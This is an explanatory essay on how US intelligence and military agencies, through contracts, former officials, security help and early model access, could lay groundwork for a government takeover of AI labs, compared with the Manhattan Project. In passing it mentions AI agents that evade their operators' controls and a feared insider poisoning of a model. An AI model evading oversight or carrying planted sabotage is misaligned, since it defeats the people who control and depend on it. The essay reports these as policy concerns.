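# How intelligence and military agencies can prepare government control of AI projects before a legal takeover

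## What government control of an AI project means and what can precede it

A small number of private companies, known as AI developers or labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Government control of an AI project means that the state, rather than the company, decides what the company trains, when it releases a model and to whom, and who holds the model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Most writing on the subject uses the term nationalization, which ordinarily means that the state takes over ownership. But ownership is a poor guide to control, because a government can decide who uses a model without owning any shares in the company, and owning shares may give it little say.

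Security agencies (intelligence services, armed forces and defence ministries) deal with AI companies long before anyone considers a takeover. They want to use the models in their own work, they fear that foreign spies will steal the weights, and they want some warning of what the next model can do. These dealings produce officials who understand how a lab works, engineers with security clearances, secure buildings, contingency plans, and a habit on both sides of talking before a launch. A government could later use all of these in a legal takeover, whether or not anyone intended this.

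### From informal influence to full legal control

A government has informal influence when a company goes along with its wishes and no law requires it to. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety. They agreed to this timetable with the White House although Congress had passed no law requiring it.

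Partial legal control begins when a government uses a binding order or law to decide some matters for a developer without changing its ownership. In June 2026, for example, an export control directive temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, while Anthropic remained privately owned. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic held that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

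Full legal control means that the state owns or directs the whole project. No American AI developer is under such control, so writers use the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as an example. The definition includes direction because a state might gain control without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes one way this could happen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work.) Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, a president can make companies accept defence contracts and can direct scarce supplies. If a president used the act to direct computing power, nobody outside a government project might be able to train a leading model, and a company could lose its AI project while still belonging to its shareholders.

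### The American agencies and their powers

The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, is mainly a customer. It picks suppliers, sets contract conditions and cancels contracts. It can also issue a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can shut the company out of defence work. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by Trump, required the Secretary of War to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose repeated conduct conflicts with the administration's policy on military AI. Any waiver lasts at most a year. Under that policy, no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

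The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies, has the same duty to end contracts for intelligence systems. The director also sets priorities for collecting information on foreign AI.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of War and handles signals intelligence and cyber operations. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director alone determines which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stressed that it is unusual for an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, to make that decision. The director cannot use the order to demand a model, because developers choose whether to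 offer early access. The White House memorandum also directs the NSA and other agencies to work with "willing" companies on threat intelligence, staff vetting, mock attacks and the protection of data centres.

On the civilian side, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models by agreement with developers and cannot compel anyone to take part. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, which are binding. Commerce can therefore restrict who receives a technology, but it is only one of the bodies consulted on the testing scheme. The NSA decides which models are dangerously capable at hacking, though it has no general power to give their developers orders.

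On 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", in an order printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. CAISI has since become CAISSI, and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The two centres and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued ten practices for handling AI agents that evade their operators' controls. These practices are also voluntary.

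### Three accounts of how control grows

The best-known forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, officials pay little attention until a few frightening demonstrations, or the discovery that Chinese spies have got into the labs, produce a consensus, and then the state moves as fast as it did over Covid in March 2020. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress appropriates trillions, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. The government would not have to nationalize the labs outright. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and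 government. His main argument was that no private company could withstand the full effort of a hostile intelligence service, so the government would have to step in to stop the theft of the weights.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, replied the same year that government control would not take the form of a single project. It argued that the industry is too large, too entangled with the rest of the economy and too well protected by law and politics for a wholesale takeover, and that the government can meet its security aims through less drastic measures. The group expected the government to add controls one at a time as worries grew, and called this process soft nationalization. Its reply describes thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe.

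| Set of levers | A mild option | A severe option |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers | Government-appointed executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Key teams merged into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
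| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on how customers use models | A state agency decides all uses |
| Computing power | Reports on clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Compulsory work for the government |
| Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of the intellectual property |
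| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Mock attacks by government auditors |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
| Shareholding | A minority stake | A full buyout |
| Profit and tax | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Capped returns for investors |

The label is too broad. One reader objected that ordinary contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly count as nationalization of any sort, and Convergence Analysis agreed. Even in the most extreme of the group's three scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys out only a single biotechnology start-up and leaves the big AI labs alone. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, similarly argues that nationalization begins with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government purchases, and that outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies.

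The Cairo Review describes three steps that can precede nationalization. The first is visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over certain training runs, releases and users. The third is operational integration, through classified development work, dependence on defence contracts, and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these steps fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. Four events could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a capability jump that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

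The disagreement is about how quickly the state takes control and how far the process goes. Aschenbrenner describes a late, abrupt move to one national project. Convergence Analysis and the Cairo Review describe many smaller moves, after which several private companies remain. A more sceptical view is that the state may never need to be more than a buyer. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points to electricity, steel, explosives and computing, which are all vital to armies and mostly in private hands. The comparison seems weaker for a product that a thief can steal in a single file, which is the risk that worries Aschenbrenner.

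Aschenbrenner was right that the idea would reach official Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". His quotation marks around "voluntarily", which implied that labs would cooperate under pressure, also look justified so far. But the labs have not merged, and no core team has moved to the desert, though the forecast has until 2028 to come true. The gradual accounts fit the record better so far, though a list of options ranging from a contract to a full buyout is hard to prove wrong. Convergence Analysis did make one firmer claim, that full nationalization would be a last resort, and that has held for two years.

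The Cairo Review's three stages of visibility, permission and integration are less convincing as a sequence. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require safety-test results from developers, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so visibility went from compulsory back to voluntary. Integration also came before permission, since Anthropic's Claude was running in classified systems before the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, and well before officials had a settled procedure for approving releases. It is also unclear how far permission is required. The testing framework that grew out of the June order is formally voluntary, yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. It is safer to treat visibility, permission and integration as three kinds of control that can advance or retreat separately.

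### What a takeover would need

On the day it takes over a lab, a government seems to need five things: knowledge of the project, people able to run it, custody of the weights and machines, a legal basis, and acceptance by the companies and their staff. None of the accounts above sets out these requirements systematically.

Knowledge of an AI project includes many routine details, such as which training runs are under way, which clusters they use, and who inside the company makes which decisions. Testing a model before release provides some of this knowledge, but a tester can learn how well a model hacks and still know very little about how the company built it.

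Skilled people are harder to secure in advance. Vinh Nguyen, who served as the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the United States one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House memorandum calls for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government, who could advise in a crisis. The reserve probably could not keep a frontier training run going, because most of the people with that skill already work for the labs.

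A government can have custody of a model's weights without having custody of everything needed to improve the model. Weights are a file, so the government can hold a copy while the company keeps its own, and it can use the model from that copy if it has enough computers. Improving the model also takes training code, data and very large computing clusters. Cloud companies own many of those clusters, so a takeover might have to reach firms that are not AI labs. The same memorandum orders a plan for high-security government computing sites, but the plan is for giving agencies access to AI and does not expressly cover training frontier models.

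A legal basis can be the fastest of the five to establish. A president can sign an order in an afternoon if a statute plausibly supports it, and the courts decide later whether the order is lawful.

Law helps least with acceptance, because researchers can resign and forcing them to stay would amount to conscription. The Cairo Review argues that even in China, where the state has far more leverage over private firms, a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind despite privileged access to state computers. Some executives are not opposed to government control in principle. OpenAI's Sam Altman, as quoted in Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, but found that unlikely "on the current trajectory". Even if a chief executive is open to it, several hundred engineers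 with other offers may not consent.

These needs take very different amounts of time to meet, which is why the informal period matters so much. Trust, expertise and secure facilities take years to build. A government with only a sound statute would get some offices and a copy of a model that its rivals would soon overtake.

### Deliberate staging and drift

Officials can lay the groundwork for a later takeover on purpose, through deliberate staging, or it can build up through drift, as agencies solve separate problems without a shared plan. For example, the government might help a lab screen its employees simply to counter espionage, but any future administration that took over the lab would inherit a workforce that had already been screened.

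Recent American conduct supports both readings. The Cairo Review describes the Fable 5 episode as improvised, with labs, a cloud provider, intelligence agencies and the White House working out a procedure as they went. A few weeks earlier, the administration had pulled back its executive order on frontier models and then issued a slightly different version, which doesn't suggest a master plan. But the same article interprets the order as partly meant to prepare for intervention in a crisis. It also cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, as an early sign of contingency planning. Contingency planning falls somewhere between staging and drift, because a planner can prepare for a takeover without wanting one. However, one senator's draft is weak evidence of what the Pentagon or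 the NSA intends.

The strongest evidence of a planned takeover would be documents, such as a draft order, a legal opinion, or records of an exercise in which officials practise running a lab. Without those, the design of an asset can indicate its purpose. A secure computing site sized for agencies to run models needs no further explanation, but one big enough to train frontier models and house several companies' research teams would need one. If the government had plenty of testers but nobody who could manage a training run, someone planning a takeover would try to fix that. Without a plan, such gaps would remain wherever no agency had an everyday reason to fill them. It would also suggest planning if an agency kept its access to a model, or its copies of it, after the contract that justified them had ended.

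By these standards, the published text of the June memorandum is at least as consistent with drift as with staging. Vetting, computing sites and the talent reserve all have ordinary uses, and no office has the job of preparing to run a developer. But Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the lack of a public plan is weak evidence that no plan exists.

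## Contracts, shared staff and security help

American intelligence agencies have no general right to look inside an American company. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, usually called the Gladstone report, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI conclude that Beijing may know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest advances, because Chinese spies face no such limits. An American agency that wants to know what a lab is building needs the lab's agreement, and the easiest way to get it is to become a customer.

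### From a purchase to a say in the model

In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but committed only $1,999,998 at the start, according to the award notice in the contracts database HigherGov. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that awards to Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI followed a month later. Each of those contracts also had a spending ceiling of $200 million.

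OpenAI's deal is an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most of the Pentagon's normal purchasing rules. If the Pentagon held a competition for the original deal and the prototype works, the law lets it give the same company a larger production deal without a new competition. A small trial can therefore grow into a lasting supply relationship with little outside scrutiny.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of the contracts, many heavily redacted, which the Pentagon released after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". This is much broader than the work OpenAI described, which was mostly office improvement, such as better access to health care for service members, along with cyber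 defence. An information-sharing clause in all four agreements lets the Pentagon brief the companies on military missions and threats, partly to inform how they develop and release their technology. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. Their engineers and policy staff also play through imagined crises with officials.

The contracts also schedule risk forecasting sessions, in which a company predicts what could go wrong with its next models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". These sessions would help a government that might one day want to run a lab, but the company chooses what to show. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies,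 such as an arms race. If she is right, the forecasts are partly marketing. The readable parts of the contracts don't give officials the training code or a vote in a lab's decisions.

Contracts become much harder to undo once analysts and soldiers depend on the model. They can depend on it only if it runs on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet, so someone must install a copy on machines that meet government security rules. Anthropic's Claude was available on these networks early, largely through Maven, a battlefield-analysis platform made by the contractor Palantir. *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* (TechSpot) calls Claude one of the few models available in classified settings. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) says it was the only model on the Pentagon's classified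 network until shortly before May 2026.

Anthropic then refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the start-up Reflection, and it added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Getting a new supplier onto secret and top-secret systems used to take 18 months or longer. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that newer entrants say it now takes less than three. The faster process is itself a form of preparation, because officials will already have practised it when the next company goes through.

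The Pentagon took longer to leave Claude than to bring in some of these other suppliers. On 10 September, about six months after the order to stop using Claude, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes his view that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough for the move to be disruptive, but it could still switch. A customer that can change suppliers in half a year has less reason to take one over.

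Running AI models on classified networks also affects who holds the weights. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the secure computers that run many of these models, so copies of the weights are probably stored on a cloud company's machines under government rules. An administration that wanted to seize a copy would know where it was stored.

An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for cleared company engineers to work inside the military and help staff use the system, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. Convergence Analysis lists the reverse arrangement, permanent government liaisons inside a lab, among its severe options. The released contracts show no such liaisons.

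The influence that agencies have gained over the models themselves is mostly over special versions. Anthropic (2025) built the Claude Gov models only for national security customers, and OpenAI offers the government custom models and "insight into its future plans", in the words of The Washington Times. Under all four 2025 contracts, the companies are expected to refine their models repeatedly for work such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

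It is disputed whether OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with a model that seldom declines military requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a version of OpenAI's contract that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording and took it out after the company rejected it. In either case, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI's account is true, a developer turned down a request about how its model behaves and still kept the contract.

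Outsiders can't check much of this. The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment is entirely blacked out. In July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the contractual safeguards. Even less is public about the intelligence agencies. In one small public deal, U.S. Cyber Command, which has shared a chief with the NSA, agreed in October 2025 to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for training on its platform, according to HigherGov (2025).

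### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy that sets out what it wants from its suppliers. In it, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and started seven projects. Three concern fighting: new tactics for using and countering AI, agents that help to manage battles, and simulation. Two concern intelligence, including one meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. The other two put AI models and agents into the daily work of the department's three million staff.

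Several of Hegseth's orders affect how AI companies work. The department's AI office must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that wants to meet it has to plan for military deployment before each launch, and probably has to start working with officials by then too. The AI office must also write benchmarks for a model's "objectivity", which would let the Pentagon measure how a model answers questions as well as how well it works.

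Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explains that a military use of AI would then need to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, not a higher one for AI. OpenAI announced in 2025 that all uses had to fit its own policies, but under the new language, the government's lawyers decide what the government may do with a model that a company supplies.

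That is a real transfer of control over use, made by contract rather than by a statute or order addressed to the company. It doesn't cover what the company trains or sells to anyone else. Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on modular systems, in which another firm's component can replace an existing one. Modularity would help an official who wanted to play suppliers off against one another, but one who expected to take over a particular lab would have little need for it.

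Defence contracts are too small to buy control of a whole company. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round, 325 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Nine AI firms that hold such contracts, or own large stakes in companies that do, had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). Some of that goes to long-standing defence suppliers such as Palantir. A leading lab could survive losing its military revenue, as Anthropic has.

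### People who cross between the labs and the state

The influence of former officials on AI companies is hard to document, though the officials themselves are easy to count. Retired general Paul Nakasone, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* notes that he also joined its safety and security committee, which advises the board on critical decisions. The Washington Times (2025) described him as a go-between for spies and AI makers. He has a board vote and many contacts, but no public record shows him carrying an agency's wishes into a board decision.

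OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, came from the Army and before that worked for the Director of National Intelligence. In June 2025 she told a conference, with few details, that she was working on projects with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defence industry. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. The group campaigns against such hiring. Its count includes people from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments, so fewer have a security background.

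Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security in August 2025. Its eleven members include a former deputy director of the CIA, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, a former acting defence secretary and two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic asked them to find uses for its models and deepen its government partnerships, but the council can only advise. One member, Richard Fontaine, has more power because he also sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of Anthropic's board. Fontaine spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

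Such appointments do not appear to give the agencies control. If they did, Anthropic should have been among the most compliant companies, because it had the council, the trustee and the former officials. Instead it refused the Pentagon's terms, which OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted. The difference seems to depend more on what each company's leaders wanted than on how many retired officials they employed. Former officials do know whom to call and how a clearance works, and they can explain a lab to a general. That knowledge would help in a takeover, but it would also help in a rescue or an ordinary sales meeting.

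Technology executives also join the Army. In June 2025 it commissioned four as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had already left OpenAI. A year later it added executives from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that members serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely. An Army spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that they would work on broad subjects, such as how to recruit and train technical people.

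The only account of results is the U.S. Army's own *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), which reports that the first four members influenced the Army's analysis of munitions supply chains, investments in its own factories, and plans for autonomous systems and drone defence. None of that is influence over an AI developer. Critics worry that companies could influence the Army, since members advise a service that buys from their companies. The Democracy Defenders Fund has asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest. The Army says that members must withdraw from any matter that affects their finances.

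In a national emergency the president can generally order reservists to active duty, which would give the Army a few people who know the industry from inside. But none of the seven now works at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and so few part-time advisers could not run a lab. The Pentagon's own AI office may matter more, because its new leaders came largely from private companies, as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes, and they work full time and control budgets.

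This movement may benefit the industry more than the agencies. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the leading AI companies shape national security policy by presenting heavy regulation as a security risk. Between 2022 and 2024, the nine firms the magazine analyzed and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who oversee the Pentagon by about 60%.

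### Security help and what it leaves behind

A lab that turns down a contract may still want help against spies. Trump offered such help in NSPM-11, the national security memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026, which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. A presidential memorandum gives orders to agencies and does not bind companies directly. But in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the four headings to become contract requirements, which would bind any company that signs.

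In a national security memorandum, Trump told the agencies to form "deep, proactive" partnerships with industry. Government Executive (2026) links this to a growing view in the White House that security agencies adopt new models too slowly. Most of the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI. EPIC, a privacy group, considers its civil liberties language lip service (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

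Section 4(c), on protecting the developers, gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The threats include distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. The White House listed six kinds of help. The table's last column is an inference about what an agency could learn or keep from each.

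| Help in section 4(c) | What the company gets | What could stay with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warning of attacks | Cleared contacts inside the company |
| Joint AI red-team exercises (mock attacks) | A list of weaknesses | The same list |
| Help with personnel vetting | Checks it cannot run alone | Names and roles of key staff |
| Joint security research | Work too costly or too secret to do alone | Engineers who know the lab's systems |
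| Data-centre protection | Stronger physical and cyber defences | Sites, layouts and access routes |
| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Tools and advice | Knowledge of the company's networks |

None of this help lets an agency give orders, but vetting comes closest. Suppose a company agrees that only vetted people may access the weights of its best model. Researchers need the weights to train the model, test it and study its inner workings, so vetting soon determines who can do the most important research. The company still formally makes the hiring decision, but a manager who has heard from the FBI that an engineer is a risk will rarely put that engineer on the project.

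The Gladstone report, based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab staff and former intelligence officers, concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. It adds that a large share of the labs' researchers are Chinese nationals, and that Beijing also pressures people, including American citizens, through relatives in China. Excluding everyone who might pose these risks would remove some of the best researchers from the best projects. US law normally forbids employers to reject most permanent residents because they are not citizens, but makes an exception where a government contract requires citizenship. Full security clearances go only to citizens, with rare exceptions. So if a contract requires cleared staff, the government's rules determine who can do that work, whatever the company prefers.

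Officials also worry about sabotage by developers who aren't spies. Emil Michael has raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it fails the military, according to Fortune (2026). Screening for this would mean asking engineers what they think of the armed forces, which is much more intrusive than asking whether they have family in China.

Security rules can also decide where the work happens. Gladstone AI argues that protection cannot be added later, so a secure project needs a new data centre with safeguards in the design and no parts from China, which takes years to build. Hegseth's strategy commits the Pentagon to help write technical standards for new secure data centres. A lab that trains its next model in a data centre that meets those standards keeps its company and its model, but it has let the government specify the building, the guards and perhaps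 the suppliers.

The national laboratories already offer a place of this kind. They belong to the Department of Energy, and three of them look after the American nuclear arsenal. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, the companies bring the models, and the laboratories bring decades of scientific data and supercomputers that can produce more of it by simulating nuclear reactions and the ageing of materials. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, which implies that there is a copy of the weights on a government-owned machine. Anthropic has opened Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore. Congress has provided $150 million for joint AI work by the laboratories and industry.

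Those partnerships put government scientists and AI lab engineers on the same problems, so the two groups get used to working together, in addition to the government gaining custody of model weights. But the partnerships don't necessarily make the weights safer. CSIS warns that every new partner and cloud connection gives hackers another way in, and that an attack on a company's software could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Without addressing who owns the companies, it recommends tightening security where the partners' systems connect and treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, the category that covers power grids and banks.

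The best argument against reading security help as preparation for a takeover is that stolen weights do the same damage whether a lab is privately or government owned. A president with no wish to own a lab would therefore still want it guarded. Gladstone is openly interested in a national project, yet it writes that the country must fix these security gaps whether or not it launches one. Some of its evidence is hard to test, since it rests on anonymous interviews and the text has redactions, but the threat is not in doubt. Gladstone's report cites the theft of AI trade secrets by a former Google engineer, and CSIS notes that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems.

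The argument is more conclusive about the motive for security help than about its effect. Effective help weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, because the weights become safe in private hands. But if the help fails, officials will already know the staff, the buildings and the weak points when they start to consider stronger measures.

### Uranium research, 1939 to 1946

The atomic bomb is the one case in which informal ties between American scientists and the state led all the way to full legal control. It began with scientists asking for attention. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, Albert Einstein signed it, and an adviser brought it to President Roosevelt in October 1939. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. (The bureau is now called NIST,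 and it houses the government's AI testing centre.)

The committee had no power over anyone. The Army and Navy provided $6,000, mainly for graphite, so that Szilard and Enrico Fermi could run experiments at Columbia University. In return the government got an early measurement of whether a chain reaction might work in graphite, and a channel between the physicists and the White House. Meanwhile, physicists were learning to keep secrets even though no law required it. In 1940 a group under Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send it papers on fission before publication, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones.

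In June 1940 Roosevelt put the uranium committee under a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush contracted with universities, and the scientists stayed on their own campuses. Columbia's contract that November was for $40,000, and by late 1941 there were about sixteen uranium projects worth some $300,000 in total. The contracts provided teams, results and a funder who could set conditions, all of which the advisory committee had lacked. Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the uranium committee for security reasons, although several of the people who understood the subject best were refugees. Army intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, but both kept working because the project needed them.

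A British study concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Roosevelt approved a full effort that autumn. The project now needed enormous plants to separate uranium and make plutonium, and Bush's organisation could not build them. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt gave construction to the Army, which created the Manhattan District in August and put General Leslie Groves in charge in September. By May 1943 the Army had also taken over Bush's research contracts. It provided land, money and first claim on scarce materials, and took over working research teams that already had contracts, security rules and a direction.

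Even then, the Army did not absorb the scientists. Groves planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, and Robert Oppenheimer was ready to serve as a lieutenant colonel, the rank that Detachment 201's members now hold. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that research would suffer under military command. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract instead, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus one dollar.

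Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, after the atomic bombings of Japan. The act gave a new civilian commission ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and of the plants that made it. All information about weapons or the production of their fuel became secret by law, whoever had discovered it, so criminal penalties replaced Breit's voluntary arrangement. The Army had supplied nearly everything the commission needed: factories, stockpiles, classified files, guarded towns and contractors who knew the work. Congress was therefore deciding who should run an existing government enterprise and did not have to take one from shareholders.

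The comparison with AI is weakest here. The universities had no uranium business to lose, and the government paid for almost everything, so each contract gave it leverage. Private investors have paid for the AI labs, and the Pentagon is a minor customer. In 1942 the state also had to build the plants because nobody else would, while today the largest computing clusters are already privately owned. The state can lock up uranium, and every kilogram it holds is one that nobody else has. A government that took a lab's model weights would still have to find and destroy any other copies before it held a monopoly. The country was also at war for most of the period, which made the physicists willing to put up with Groves. Many left for the universities as soon as the war ended.

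The sequence does carry over in one respect, because secrecy, vetting and contracts all came before the Army and sped its arrival. But radar began the same way. In 1940 Bush's committee signed a contract for a radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which grew to nearly 4,000 staff under similar wartime secrecy. The laboratory closed at the end of 1945. Congress created no radar commission, and private manufacturers kept making radar sets and selling them to the armed forces, airlines and shipping companies.

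## Early access to unreleased models

Security agencies seek information about unreleased models before they seek authority over them, because an agency that doesn't know a model exists, or how dangerous it is, cannot sensibly delay its launch, choose its users or take over its development. President Roosevelt learned about fission because physicists wrote to him, but an official who wants to know what an AI lab will release next spring has to ask. Even the lab may not be sure, since developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

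### Four kinds of access

On 27 August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not specify what kind of access he meant. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that the word can cover several arrangements. These differ a good deal in what they give an agency.

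| Kind of access | What the agency can learn | What it can do | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service on the company's computers | How the model answers, and how well it does a task | Use the model within the company's limits | The company, in minutes |
| A copy inside a government network | How the model performs on secret material | Use it where the company cannot watch | Either side, but slowly |
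| Testing before release | What the model can do before rivals and enemies find out | Fix its own systems, warn others, ask for changes | The company, or the end of the agreed period |
| The weights themselves | The model's inner workings | Run it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards | Nobody, once a copy exists |

An agency can have a model running inside a government network without possessing its weights. A cloud company may run the model on locked-down machines that let analysts query it but not open the weights file. Agencies can test a model before release through a remote service or on a copy, and the testing is valuable mostly because it gives them early access.

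None of the four reveals much about how the company made the model or what it will train next. The United States once required companies to report some of this.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

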